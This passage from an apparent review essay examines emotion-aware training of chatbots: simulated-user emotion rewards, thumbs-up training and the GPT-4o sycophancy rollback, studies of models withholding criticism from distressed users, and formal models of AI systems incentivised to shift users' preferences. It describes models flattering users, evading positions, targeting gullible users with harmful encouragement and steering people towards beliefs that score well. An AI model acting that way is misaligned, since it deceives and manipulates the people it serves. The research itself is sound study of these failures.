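A simulated user's emotion is another language model's guess about how a person would feel. RLVER cites SAGE's correlation with an established psychological questionnaire as evidence that the guesses are realistic. The correlation was 0.82, but the questionnaire was filled in by DeepSeek-V3, not a person, after it read the inner thoughts it had written while playing the user. The correlation shows that the model's outputs are consistent with one another, not that a person would have felt the same way.

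Zhang and colleagues also asked four people to read 100 conversations and judge whether the user's mood should rise or fall. On average, the readers agreed with SAGE 85% of the time and with one another 79%. SAGE seems to match an onlooker's judgement about as well as another onlooker does. But what onlookers expect may differ from what the user feels, as with the social media posts described earlier. The test measured agreement only on the direction of the change, whereas RLVER's reward depends on its size.

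Other comparisons suggest that simulated users are often more pleasant than real ones. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that conversations written by language models were significantly more positive than human ones in almost every comparison. In early versions of *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, simulated users thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers then made these users less patient by telling them to leave once they expected no more useful information, and many ended the conversation in apparent frustration.

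Studies of practical tasks also find differences between people and simulated users. In Feng and colleagues' study, paid participants wrote much shorter requests than simulated users did. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compared the two groups under almost identical conditions and found significant differences in behaviour and some similarities. But these studies mostly compare what users write and do, not how they feel after an answer. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) comes closer by including emotional expression in a framework for comparing people with simulated users.

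If a simulated user reacts too positively to one kind of reply, training will produce more of that kind. A simulated user who was equally too cheerful after every reply would do no harm, because the ranking of the replies would stay the same. RLVER's models learned to praise users more, which might be what people want or might reflect a quirk of DeepSeek-V3. To find out, researchers could have real people rate their mood after each of several replies, then test whether the simulator predicts how the ratings differ between replies, not just the average mood.

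### Training on approval and the GPT-4o rollback

Approval is much easier to collect than emotion, because users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In 2024, Williams and colleagues found that even if only 2% of simulated users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, a chatbot trained on those ratings learned to recognise those users and give it to them, while treating everyone else properly. Extra safety training and data filtering helped only in some cases, and standard sycophancy tests often missed the problem.

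Williams and colleagues used simulated users and gave the vulnerable ones lasting traits, such as being gullible or dependent on the chatbot. But a model that can recognise a gullible person from text might also recognise someone who is easily influenced only when distressed.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. The company believes that these changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

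OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company did not test specifically for sycophancy before launches and decided to trust the users' response. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

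The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal it had added to the reward. If people approve of flattery, a model that flatters them will do well in both training and the trial.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account, it also promised to change how it approves releases. It said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when trials with users went well, test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' opinions, and in some cases run an early trial phase for volunteers.

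The episode wasn't a controlled experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report the effect of each. Users also disagree about whether sycophancy is bad. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions and found that about 9.5% expressed serious concern about ChatGPT's sycophancy and about 10% were positive about it, sometimes because it had supported people through a difficult time.

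Approval and emotion can also conflict. An angry user may give a thumbs-up to a reply that makes them angrier. A reward based on emotion would discourage that reply if it counted anger as negative, but it could still favour false reassurance. Measuring long-term satisfaction might reveal both problems, since people may eventually regret acting in anger or discover that the reassurance was false. But long-term satisfaction is hard to attribute to a single answer, and Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a chatbot, can be much harder to predict than hearts.

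## What adapting to a user's mood does to the quality and honesty of answers

People tend to trust a chatbot more when it responds to their feelings, but it is less clear that it helps them more. In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI*, Brun, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 30 people an invented computer problem and an invented mood, such as longing to get home after a rough day at work. Each person then talked to one of two versions of a support chatbot, chosen at random. One matched its tone to the emotion that software detected in the person's messages, while the other had instructions to stay stoic and focus on the problem.

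About two-thirds of the participants said the chatbot had solved their problem, with no significant difference between the emotion-sensitive version and the other, and negative emotions fell by similar amounts with both. Yet people rated their trust in the emotion-sensitive version at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for the other, and thought it knew more, although both versions ran on the same model. The study was small enough to miss even a 25-point difference in problems solved, and the participants were mostly friends and relatives of the researchers acting out a mood. Still, it suggests that a sympathetic tone can lead people to trust a chatbot more than its answers justify.

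The evidence is better for adapting the timing of help. Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, had 32 people answer general-knowledge questions while software used their mouse movements and the electrical activity of their skin to estimate when they were struggling. The software then offered them an explanation written by a language model. People got 62% of the questions right when the offers followed these estimates, 55% when the offers came at random, and 51% when the researchers deliberately mistimed them. The well-timed version also made slightly more offers, which may explain part of the gain.

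The software correctly judged whether someone wanted help only 61% of the time. That was good enough because people could decline an offer they didn't need. A chatbot that misjudges whether a user wants comfort or a plan makes a more serious mistake, since the user gets the wrong answer. The study also measured mental effort rather than mood.

The system in *Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) used a webcam to estimate whether each of 20 people was engaged, confused, frustrated or bored, and could switch to simpler words, an example or a summary in the middle of an answer. Conversations took 73 seconds on average, compared with 100 for the same model without adaptation and 93 for GPT-4o. People scored about 90% on a quiz afterwards in all three conditions, so the changes of style did no measurable harm to their learning. But the study had no version that switched styles at random, so simpler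 explanations might have saved time whatever people's faces showed.

The results for emotional support itself are less encouraging. Tsai and colleagues spent a week comparing ordinary GPT-4o with their own chatbot, which let users switch between comfort and practical advice. Fear of missing out, self-blame and rumination fell by similar amounts with both. Some people may not want an empathetic tone from a machine. One participant in *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) complained that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying", while others liked it.

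### Models withhold criticism when they know the user's mood

Information about a user's mood can also make a model less candid. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested seven models on 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, and 400 from a forum for unpopular opinions. They first asked each model, using five wordings, to comment on each post as if a stranger had written it, and took the majority verdict. Then they sent the same post as a message from the user and compared the verdict in the reply with the majority verdict. GPT-4.1 labelled the verdicts and ignored tone, so gently worded criticism still counted as criticism.

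One poster had served on a jury without revealing that they knew the defendant, and had pushed the other jurors to convict. The model's response called this highly unethical when the post came from a stranger, but said only that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial when it came from the user. When the model was also told that the user had been feeling sad, its response called it interesting that the user had kept their cool.

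Even without any information about mood, the models often withheld criticism from the user. Llama 3.3 faulted the writer in 175 posts about conflicts when they were presented as a stranger's, but dropped the criticism in 81 of them (46.3%) when they were presented as the user's own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, dropping it in 52 of 188 (27.7%). Changes in the other direction were rare, at one in 25 for Llama and none in 12 for Claude, so random variation can't explain the pattern. However, only the stranger's version came with a request for an evaluation, which may explain some of the missing criticism.

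That problem doesn't affect the comparison between moods, where the only change was a description of how the user had been feeling. All seven moods increased the share of criticism that models withheld. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the increase was 17 to 25 percentage points. Averaged across the models, loneliness had the largest effect (12.9 points), followed by distress (10.3), and joy had the smallest (7.8). Since even joy had more than half the effect of loneliness, much of the change may come from mentioning any mood. Adding a neutral personal detail, such as a hobby, would show whether only emotional information has this effect.

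On the posts about opinions, users' negative moods mostly led models to stop taking a position. Among the roughly 38 posts that GPT-4o had disagreed with when they came from a stranger, the share on which it took no position rose by 63 percentage points when the user was angry and by 58 when the user was distressed. Outright agreement stayed rare. Li and colleagues call this failure to take a position evasive sycophancy, and a test that counts only agreement with the user would miss it.

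The effect also depends on how the model gets information about the user's mood. Claude's verdicts changed little when the system prompt described the mood, but Claude withheld 16 points more criticism when users themselves said they were distressed. A developer therefore can't prevent the problem just by keeping mood out of the model's stored notes. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

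A model's verdict on a stranger can be wrong. Claude faulted the writers of 94% of the posts about conflicts and Qwen only 58%, so at least one of them was often wrong, and a softer reply may sometimes be fairer. But how the juror felt weeks later has no bearing on whether hiding a conflict of interest was wrong, so the right verdict should be the same for a lonely user and a contented one.

### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

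Suppose the woman who has fallen behind at work writes that her manager is trying to push her out. A chatbot could soothe her by saying that anyone would find this frightening, reframe the situation by suggesting that the manager may have noticed because they want to help, or endorse her account by agreeing that the manager is treating her badly. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) measured these three responses separately in 8,930 replies that GPT-5.6 wrote to Reddit posts from people venting or seeking advice.

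They assessed each response for three behaviours. One, soothing, includes treating feelings as understandable, calming intense emotion and affirming the person's worth. Two other language models recorded whether each behaviour was present and, if so, rated its strength from 1 to 4. The correlation between soothing and endorsing was only 0.04, so in practice a reply can comfort someone without agreeing with them.

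GPT-5.6 answered each post three times: with no special instruction, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. The table gives the change from the reply with no instruction, in standard deviations.

| Instruction | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply as a close friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Reply as a licensed therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

The therapist instruction is the most direct evidence here that a model can become more comforting and less likely to agree at the same time, though the effects are modest and the study covered only the first reply in a conversation. People who were venting also received more endorsement than people who asked for advice, by 0.31 standard deviations, or 0.23 after adjusting for topic and negativity.

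Chi and colleagues then asked 94 adults without clinical training to look for the same behaviours. They compared the majority view of these lay raters with cases on which two clinically trained annotators agreed:

| Behaviour | Lay raters noticed it when present | Lay raters reported it when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 41% |
| Reframing | 67% | 20% |
| Endorsing | 60% | 14% |

Chi and colleagues conclude that lay evaluation has a blind spot for endorsement, but the figures suggest that lay raters were just more reluctant to call something endorsement. The gap between the two columns is 45 to 47 points for every behaviour, so they could tell presence from absence about equally well for all three. There were also only 30 confirmed cases of endorsement, and the two trained annotators agreed much less about it than about soothing (0.40 against 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement).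 The lay raters still missed 12 of the 30 cases, which is a problem in practice.

Their overall ratings did not reveal the difference either. They scored the friend's replies 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78.

### What labels from distressed users could teach a model

If raters were indifferent between endorsing and reframing, training on their labels would not teach a model to endorse. But Chi and colleagues tested only whether the friend and therapist differed by less than half a point in helpfulness, and a preference much smaller than that can affect training.

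Suppose distressed users choose the endorsing reply over the reframing one 55% of the time and calm users choose it 45% of the time. If 40% of the labels come from distressed users, the endorsing reply wins 49% of all comparisons. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that writes both replies equally often, the ideal policy endorses about 40% of the time, whatever the user's mood. With a state-conditioned reward, it endorses 88% of the time for distressed users and 12% for calm ones. Recording mood accurately would therefore make the model's answer about the same manager depend mainly on how the user felt.

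These percentages are invented. The lay raters were judging replies to strangers, and none of these studies collected preference labels from people while they were distressed. The real preference could be stronger, because someone who already believes her manager is against her may see agreement as accurate rather than flattering. It could also be weaker, because in Pauw and colleagues' study, people with stronger emotions wanted more help seeing things differently.

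A distressed user is the best judge of whether a reply comforted her, but not of whether her manager is treating her unfairly. A developer could therefore collect the two judgements separately, with trained raters assessing the verdict without knowing the user's mood:

$$r(x,y,s) = r_{\text{tone}}(x,y,s) + \lambda\, r_{\text{verdict}}(x,y)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on the verdict, and only the reward for tone depends on the state $s$. Language models might do some of the rating, since the two that Chi and colleagues used agreed fairly well with the trained annotators' average (0.63 to 0.72 on the same scale).

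This split doesn't guarantee a stable verdict. If distressed users find a softened verdict much more comforting, the gain in the first term can outweigh the loss in the second. A stricter requirement is that the verdict $v$ that a reply expresses, including no verdict at all, should have the same probability in every mood:

$$\pi(v \mid x, s) = \pi(v \mid x)$$

Li and colleagues' method could test this directly by comparing a model's verdicts on the same post across user moods. Requiring the same answer regardless of mood makes sense for facts and for judgements of what someone has already done, but less so for advice about what to do next, because exhaustion can be a good reason not to confront a manager tonight.

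### When a gentler or later answer is right

One could object that a good friend doesn't list someone's mistakes while they are crying. This is a good argument for gentler wording, and Li and colleagues' results don't count against it, because their labels ignored tone. It may also be a good argument for delaying criticism. The study examined only one reply to each post, so it couldn't distinguish a chatbot that would comfort the user first and raise the criticism in its next message from one that would never raise it.

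Delaying criticism is honest only if the criticism eventually comes, and a user who feels better may close the chat before hearing it. A chatbot could reduce this risk by saying that it sees part of the situation differently and asking whether the user wants to discuss it now. The user then knows there is more to hear and can choose when to hear it. Some things can't wait, such as a warning that a symptom may be dangerous.

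Distressed people can also benefit from a challenge. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people who had been through a breakup either to one session with a chatbot that helped them reframe their beliefs or to assessments alone. They report a lasting reduction in distress. The trial didn't include a chatbot that only offered comfort, so it can't show that reframing works better than comfort, but it suggests that reframing need not be unkind.

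Letting users choose whether to get AI support may matter as much as its tone. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) bases that conclusion on studies comparing an empathetic chatbot with a human listener. It also reports that AI support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it.

### Can training change the tone without changing the verdict?

None of these studies shows that training can adapt a model's tone to a user's mood without changing its judgments. The best-known attempt to change only the tone made models less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and rewrote the replies to be warmer, aiming to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

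The warm models gave wrong answers to factual and medical questions 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals, on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. These models were warm to everyone, so the experiment didn't test adaptation to mood. But an adaptive model would probably be warmest to sad users, and the gap was largest for them.

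To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the larger models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be cold. Error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, which suggests that the warmth caused the errors.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They added a control that the earlier study lacked, training models on the original replies with no change of tone. Llama 8B's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% whether it was trained on the original replies or the warm ones. This suggests that training on the conversations themselves lowered accuracy and that the warm tone had little further effect.

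Both findings could be right. Shi and colleagues used models with about eight billion parameters and nearly ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues. Small models may lose accuracy from almost any training of this kind. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on larger models, where warmth may be the main cause of lost accuracy. Training the larger models on the unchanged replies would help settle the dispute.

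Shi and colleagues also came closest to testing adaptive tone. They used about 4,800 examples similar to the test questions and trained one version of each model to be warm throughout. They trained another to be direct about mathematics, firm when correcting users, professional about medicine and warm in emotional conversations. The table gives honesty scores, where 1 is fully honest, on 125 questions that test whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

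| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone matched to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Training the three models to match their tone to the task made them all more honest than training them to be constantly warm, but only one became more honest than its original version. The adaptive versions also showed less empathy than the warm ones, which scored highest of the three versions in 17 of 18 comparisons. Sycophancy remained severe. Llama resisted it on 9.6% of questions after the adaptive training, up from 3.7% before.

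The firm examples taught the models to disagree with users, so the test changed the models' verdicts as well as their tone. The tone depended on the subject of the question, not on the user's mood, so a model trained this way might give the woman the same professional answer about a medical worry on Sunday and on Wednesday.

Shi and colleagues added emotional statements to factual questions when testing the models. Honesty improved in all six versions, and resistance to sycophancy rose slightly, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues' findings. But the sycophancy test made models choose between set answers, so they couldn't avoid taking a position. Medical reasoning got worse in five of the six versions. The original Llama's score fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed emotional users to crisis services instead of answering their question.

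These results all come from prompting or from imitating example replies, whereas RLHF optimises a reward. In a single preliminary run, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7B model with a reward based mainly on empathy, with added terms for reply length and quality. The model became more empathetic, but also worse at recalling facts and less honest. They suggest trying a reward that scores empathy and correctness together, as do Ibrahim and colleagues.

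## Which of a person's changing preferences a model should serve

Even if a reward scores both empathy and correctness, someone has to decide which of a person's opinions of an answer counts. Suppose that on Sunday night the woman who has fallen behind at work wants to go over everything her manager has done wrong. If the chatbot leaves the subject alone, she will be calm by Monday evening. If it does as she asks, she will still be distressed and want to go over it all again. In either case, she will approve of how the chatbot treated her. Accurate labels from both moods would show that her preferences conflict, but not which ones the model should serve.

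### A decision process in which the person changes

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, a fixed formula gives it a reward, and the situation changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the person change too. Their dynamic-reward decision process has five parts:

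$$\langle \mathcal{S},\ \Theta,\ \mathcal{A},\ \mathcal{T},\ \{R_\theta\} \rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of situations outside the person, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how the person values a step, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)$ gives the probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state, so an action can change the person as well as the world. Finally, $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ is the value that someone in state $\theta$ gives to a step. (Here $s$ is the outside situation, and $\theta$ replaces the $s$ used for the person's state until now.)

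A person in one state can also have preferences about what happens while they are in another. On Monday the woman can judge what the chatbot did on Sunday, and she can also judge ahead of time, on Sunday, what it should do on Monday. The state-conditioned rewards described earlier record only what she thinks of an answer in the mood she is in when she receives it.

A policy is optimal for $\theta$ if it maximizes the expected total of $R_\theta$. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every state the person could reach.

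A change of mood doesn't always create this ambiguity. If the woman agrees, whether calm or distressed, that she should get comfort when distressed and a plan when calm, one policy suits her in both moods. Carroll and colleagues similarly doubt that someone who turns down breakfast because they have just eaten has really changed their preferences. The choice between comfort and a plan may often be like this. The grievance is different, because her view of what the chatbot should do on a given evening depends on whether she is calm or distressed when she judges it.

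### How moment-by-moment reward favours influence

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In that state, Bob values being shown the theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he is a believer, he values being shown them at 100.

An obvious objective is to add up how much Bob values each step at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. Over $H$ steps, always showing him the theories earns

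$$-100 + 100(H-1)$$

while leaving him alone earns $10H$. After two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so leaving him alone is better. After three they are 100 and 30, and after ten they are 800 and 100. The system therefore does best by turning Bob into a believer if it plans more than two steps ahead, even though he objects at the start.

Bob could try to protect himself by rating the first step at −10,000, but that would work only until the believing Bob raised his own ratings in response. Adding up the values assumes that a point means the same in both states, and the numbers give no evidence that it does.

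A second example has the same mathematical structure but concerns a passing state. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she values the nudge at −100. Once energised, she values it at 100 and thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would approve of influencing Diana but not Bob. If they are right, no formula that uses only these numbers can give the right answer in both cases. The developer also has to judge which state's preferences should take priority and why.

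### Why recording the state does not settle the question

A developer who learns one reward with the person's state as an input, $R(s,\theta,a)$, must still choose which state to use when scoring each step. The natural choice is the person's state at the time, but that gives the real-time reward, which favours influencing Bob.

Real-time reward can even favour influence that the person rejects in every state. Carroll and colleagues give an example with two states. In the first, the person values doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0. In the second, the values are 25 and 20, so the person prefers doing nothing by 5 points in both states. Starting from the first state, doing nothing for two steps earns $5+5=10$. Influencing the person at the first step moves them to the second state, and doing nothing there brings the total to $0+25=25$.

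Influencing the person scores highest here because every score is 20 points higher in the second state. This gap could come from the undetermined constant $c$ discussed earlier, or from a reward based on emotion scores.

### Freezing the first preference

A developer could instead learn a reward from what the person wants at the start and use it throughout. If Bob starts in his natural state, a model trained on this reward leaves him alone. If he starts as a believer, the model keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he happens to recover, the reward favours turning him back into a believer. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining later may not help, because Bob the believer would ask for more conspiracy theories.

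They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns its reward from a user called Charlie while he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot would then encourage that thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question it. A reward learned from the woman on Sunday night would likewise favour going over her grievance on Monday, even if she no longer wanted to.

Fixing the reward to a person's initial preferences doesn't remove the incentive to change people either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he then values each step as a poet at −10.

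### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and the grievance example shows how they differ. Suppose there are two evenings, Sunday and Monday. When distressed, the woman values going over the grievance at 2 and leaving it alone at 0. When calm, she values going over it at 0 and leaving it alone at 1. In each mood, she judges both evenings by the values she holds in that mood.

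The last two columns show on which evenings the best policy has the chatbot go over the grievance. In the third column, she is calm on Monday whatever the chatbot does. In the fourth, she is distressed after any evening when the chatbot goes over the grievance and calm after any other.

| Objective | What it maximises | If the chatbot doesn't affect her mood | If going over it keeps her distressed |
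|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each evening's value to her that evening | Sunday only | Both |
| Final reward | Both evenings' value to her at the end | Neither | Both |
| Initial reward | Both evenings' value to her on Sunday | Both | Both |
| Natural shifts reward | Each evening's value to her as she would have been without the chatbot | Sunday only | Sunday only |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, without altering how her state would have changed | Sunday only | Neither |
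| Myopic reward | The current evening's value to her now | Sunday only | Both |
| Privileged reward | Both evenings' value to her in one chosen state, here calm | Neither | Neither |
| ParetoUD | No total; it must be at least as good as doing nothing in every state's view | Neither | Neither |

The third column shows that the objectives favour different choices even when the chatbot has no influence on her. Influence makes these differences more serious. Final reward switches from neither evening to both, because the chatbot can now determine who makes the final judgement. Natural shifts reward treats her on Monday as the calm person she would have been without that influence, so it oddly leaves the subject alone although she is still distressed.

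Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to final reward if each word fragment counts as a step, because raters judge an answer after reading all of it. If each reply counts as a step, RLHF is closer to myopic reward. These comparisons are loose, since ordinary reward models mix labels from many people and states.

### Why a short horizon does not remove the problem

In the fourth column, a chatbot that ignores Monday still keeps the woman distressed, as a side effect of giving the reply she likes best on Sunday.

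A shorter planning horizon prevents some kinds of influence. A system that looks two steps ahead cannot learn a form of persuasion that takes ten, and gains beyond its horizon cannot offset Bob's initial −100. But a short horizon can also hide the later harms of influence. Clickbait gets a click today but makes people trust the recommendations less later, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this.

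Longer horizons bring back the incentive to change people in ways that raise reward. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case with two cognitive states, predictable outcomes and an irreversible change. If the change eventually makes the average real-time reward higher than it could be otherwise, the best policy makes the change once the horizon is long enough.

A system can also plan further ahead than it appears to. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to choose whichever reply it predicts will keep the user subscribed longest, then repeatedly retrains it on the results. The chatbot chooses one reply at a time, but if its predictions are accurate enough, its policy approaches the one that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find.

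### When caution permits only inaction

ParetoUD, the strictest of the eight objectives, accepts a policy $\pi$ only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total value in the eyes of state $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the acceptable policies, it picks one that no other acceptable policy beats in one state's view without losing in another's.

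This rule can allow useful help. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. In every state, Taylor would prefer either career to staying undecided, so the system may encourage either one. The woman might also be glad in both moods to learn how to ask for more time at work. But a policy fails if the person would object to it in even one state. Doing nothing always passes, and it is the only policy that passes for Bob.

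Doing nothing is also hard to define for a chatbot, because staying silent when a distressed person has asked for help is likely to affect them too.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, and that influencing preferences is neither avoidable nor always bad. They would instead maximise an estimate of the person's wellbeing within several limits. One of these compares the person's expected state under policy $\pi$ with their expected state under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

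$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \le B, \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance, $B$ limits the total influence, and $\delta_{\max}$ limits the influence at any one time. The baseline can be something other than inaction, such as a human tutor for an educational system.

The limit on the total mainly restricts lasting changes. A mood shift of size 1 that lasts one day adds 1 to the total, while a shift of only 0.1 that lasts 100 days adds 10. The limit on each moment mainly restricts sudden swings. Taken literally, it could stop a chatbot from quickly calming someone who is panicking, unless the baseline is a kind friend who would do the same.

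Kanwal and Tran also require that the person later endorse what happened, that their factual beliefs stay at least as accurate, and that the system keep more options open when it is unsure what they want. The last requirement suits moods well, because a chatbot could help the woman draft an angry message on Sunday without sending it. However, the proposal is a sketch, with no values for $B$ and $\delta_{\max}$ and no tested way to measure $\theta$.

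### Serving the present self

The simplest position is to give Diana what she wants now, since she is the one living through the evening. This respects her autonomy, and she might reasonably resent a trainer that overrules her because she will feel different later.

Serving a person's current preference works well for a brief mood if the effects of the answer pass with the mood. If she wants a gentle tone tonight, she will have little reason to object tomorrow when she is calmer. It works badly if she wants to resign by email at midnight, because the consequences may outlast the mood. When a preference has changed for good, the chatbot can adapt at once, for example by no longer offering reassurance if she has come to dislike it in any mood. But it adapts just as readily to a change that it caused itself.

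### Serving the considered or later self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a person as an impulsive "system 1" and a thoughtful "system 2", and count only system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. On this view, someone who finishes a bowl of chips at a party while hoping that the host won't refill it actually prefers no refill.

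In their model, someone looks at a series of items on a platform. Each is worth $v$ on average to the thoughtful system, and the time it takes is worth $W$ elsewhere. After each item, the thoughtful system still wants more with probability $q$. Whatever it wants, the impulsive system goes on to the next item with probability $p$. If the person visits at all, the expected length of the session and its expected value to the thoughtful system are

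$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

When $v=2$, $W=1$ and $q=0.8$, a person with no impulsive viewing looks at 5 items and gains 5. If the platform makes its content more compulsive, raising $p$ to 0.8, they look at 9 items and gain only 1. At $p=5/6$ they look at 10 items and gain nothing, and at higher values of $p$ they stop visiting. But raising $q$ to 0.9 with no impulsive viewing also produces sessions of 10 items, with a gain of 10, so the platform can't tell from a session's length whether the person gained anything from it.

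This model gives no weight to the impulsive system's wishes, which suits snacking better than distress. A distressed person's wish for comfort is often sensible, and they often still endorse it when calm. A chatbot that treated every strong feeling as a lapse would ignore needs that people have only when they are distressed.

Perhaps users could correct the system themselves. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead they would have to think. A system that maximises engagement offers either a tempting item worth $r_a$ to the user or a better one worth $r_b$. The user can turn down tempting items to teach the system what they want, but loses $r_a$ each time. When other users' behaviour makes the system favour tempting items, this effort is worthwhile only if the user's planning horizon, measured in interactions, is longer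 than

$$\frac{r_b}{r_b-r_a}$$

If the items are worth 1 and 0.8, the user must look more than five interactions ahead. A button for signalling disinterest would lower that threshold. It falls to 3.5 if pressing the button reduces the user's payoff by 0.1 and tempting items hold their attention twice as long as better ones.

Shirali lets a person's interests differ between sessions, so someone in a new mood may have to start steering the system again, and the mood may pass before their effort has any effect. The people who most need to steer the system may be the least able to. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that hunger and arousal change how impatient people are. A chatbot that validates everything a user says could therefore hold a distressed person's attention for a long time before they redirect the chatbot.

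Another option is to let the later self decide. As Carroll and colleagues recount, Laurie Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. This test would protect the woman from helping to start a quarrel that she regrets on Monday, but it would also permit what happened to Bob the believer, since he approves of it afterwards. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew therefore proposed a stricter test, that people should approve both before and after the nudge. This would protect Bob, but it would also rule out nudging Diana while she was tired.

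Pettigrew has also suggested that people facing such choices give weight to each of their selves. If the woman's distressed self has weight $w$ and her calm self $1-w$, going over the grievance on Sunday is worth $2w$ and leaving it alone is worth $1-w$. The chatbot should go over it if $w$ is more than one third. The weights make the compromise explicit, but someone still has to choose $w$ and decide that the two moods' points are comparable.

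### Keeping one stable standard

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that changes in people's circumstances explain behaviour better than changes in their tastes do. On this view, the woman has a stable preference for comfort when she is distressed and a plan when she is calm, and her mood is one of her circumstances. A developer can therefore believe her preferences are stable and still need to know her mood. Using an ordinary reward model requires the stronger assumption that any mood not shown in the text can be ignored.

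That assumption has advantages. The reward model always gives the same text the same score, so developers can test its behaviour before release. All the labels contribute to one ranking, and nobody has to record or infer anyone's emotions. The policy also has less incentive to steer users' moods, because a mood can affect an answer's score only if it shows in the text. Some incentive can remain in long conversations, though, where the policy might steer people towards messages that are easy to answer with high-scoring replies.

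An average over moods has the disadvantage of favouring the moods in which people most often give feedback. In the earlier example with a calm majority, training favoured the plan, which didn't help distressed users at all. If people mostly gave feedback late at night, the supposedly stable standard would reflect what they want at that hour, which might be predictable but not necessarily what they would want after careful thought.

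A fixed standard also adapts slowly to lasting change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly criticises personalised assistants for aiming at the preferences they currently infer and so failing to account for changes in the user or in society. Its model concerns whole populations, where a strongly aligned system could accurately reflect values that people are abandoning.

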